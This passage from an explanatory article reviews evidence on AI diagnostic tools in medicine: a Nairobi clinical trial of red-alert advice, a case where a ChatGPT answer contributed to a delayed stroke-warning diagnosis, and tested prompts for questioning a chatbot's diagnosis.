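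The tool improved the recorded decisions. Experienced family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, while the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Some of this gain may reflect better notes rather than better decisions, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the notes that the reviewers read. But Agweyu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, in which an almost identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment.

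Patients did not clearly benefit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

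The tool may still help patients. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients get better with little treatment. Better decisions may therefore change few outcomes. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

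More surprisingly, clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice in red alerts. Reviewers rated the advice in 92% of 1,000 such alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these responses were to good advice, because only 82 alerts had advice that the reviewers hadn't rated as safe and appropriate.

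In Nairobi, clinicians ignored correct warnings more often than they accepted wrong ones. One possible reason is that the red alerts flagged something they had already written as wrong, whereas the doctors in Pakistan could read the model's suggestion before deciding. Clinicians would show the same resistance to a model that checks for conflicting findings.

### A warning sign explained away

Patients are less able than doctors to judge an answer, and they may want a particular one. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger et al., 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who developed double vision shortly after catheter ablation, which treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring small areas of heart tissue. The doctor who performed the ablation called the double vision a harmless after-effect, but told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency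 department if it came back.

When it did, he instead asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation. He had already thought of a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. According to the reply, visual disturbance was possible and in most cases temporary, and he should inform his doctor. He stayed at home.

About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. His left hand was numb and clumsy. The symptoms went away within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit, and the scans showed no permanent damage. The doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain, which can be a warning of a stroke. They changed his medication, and he went home after two days.

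The paper's title puts too much of the blame on ChatGPT. A doctor had given the patient the same reassurance first, and the patient had disregarded the doctor's advice about what to do next. ChatGPT's answer was true, but the question left out the possibility that worried the patient most. He later called the reply a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and described the doctors' explanation as partly incomprehensible.

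Saenger and colleagues then asked ChatGPT whether the visual disturbances could be caused by a stroke. It replied that they could and advised against delaying medical care. This shows how much the wording mattered, but not that the model could recognise a stroke, because asking "could this be" encourages a yes. The result also comes from a model that is long obsolete.

Patients can make the opposite mistake and disregard a correct suggestion, as many of Bean and colleagues' participants did.

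### Questions to put to a chatbot's diagnosis

Researchers have tested some of the ways in which a patient or doctor might question a diagnosis. Others are only sensible advice.

| What to do or ask | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write down your own view before reading the chatbot's | Tested: doctors and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first |
| Describe the findings without naming the condition you suspect | Tested: models copied clinicians' diagnoses, and simulated patients with a wrong theory made them less accurate |
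| "Explain your diagnosis step by step" | Tested with radiologists: more accurate than working without AI, but it may not help to catch errors |
| "Consider how common each condition is, the time course and the whole picture" | Tested on models: fewer fell for a vivid detail |
| "What do you still need to know?" | Partly tested: prompts can make models ask more questions, but it is unclear whether diagnoses improve |
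| "Are you sure?" | Similar prompts tested: two of four models became less accurate |
| "Which findings does this not explain, and which count against it?" | Sensible advice, based on the finding-by-finding check |
| "Which sign or test would separate the leading causes?" | Sensible advice, and a list of warning signs helped Orenstein |
| "Which dangerous cause must a doctor rule out?" | Sensible advice, though a related instruction had a cost |

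Nadkarni and Omar's study found this drawback. Across 100 cases with a vivid detail, the three leading models chose the tempting diagnosis 51% of the time. Telling them to consider how common each condition is reduced this to 26%, but telling them to give weight to rare and serious causes raised it to 74%. For a painful Horner syndrome, the first instruction might lead a model to favour cluster headache and the second carotid dissection. It therefore seems better to ask separately which cause is most likely and which one a doctor must rule out.

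Doctors who form their own view before seeing the model's answer may do worse on average. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first and then revised. Deferring to an accurate model can improve average results, even though it is harmful when the model is wrong. A doctor might reasonably read the model's answer first for ideas in a low-risk case, but not when relying on their own judgement to catch a dangerous error.

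Patients often can't tell whether the chatbot's answers to these questions are right. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, suggests that patients tell a doctor what they noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. A patient with a newly drooping eyelid and neck pain should do this at an emergency department the same day.
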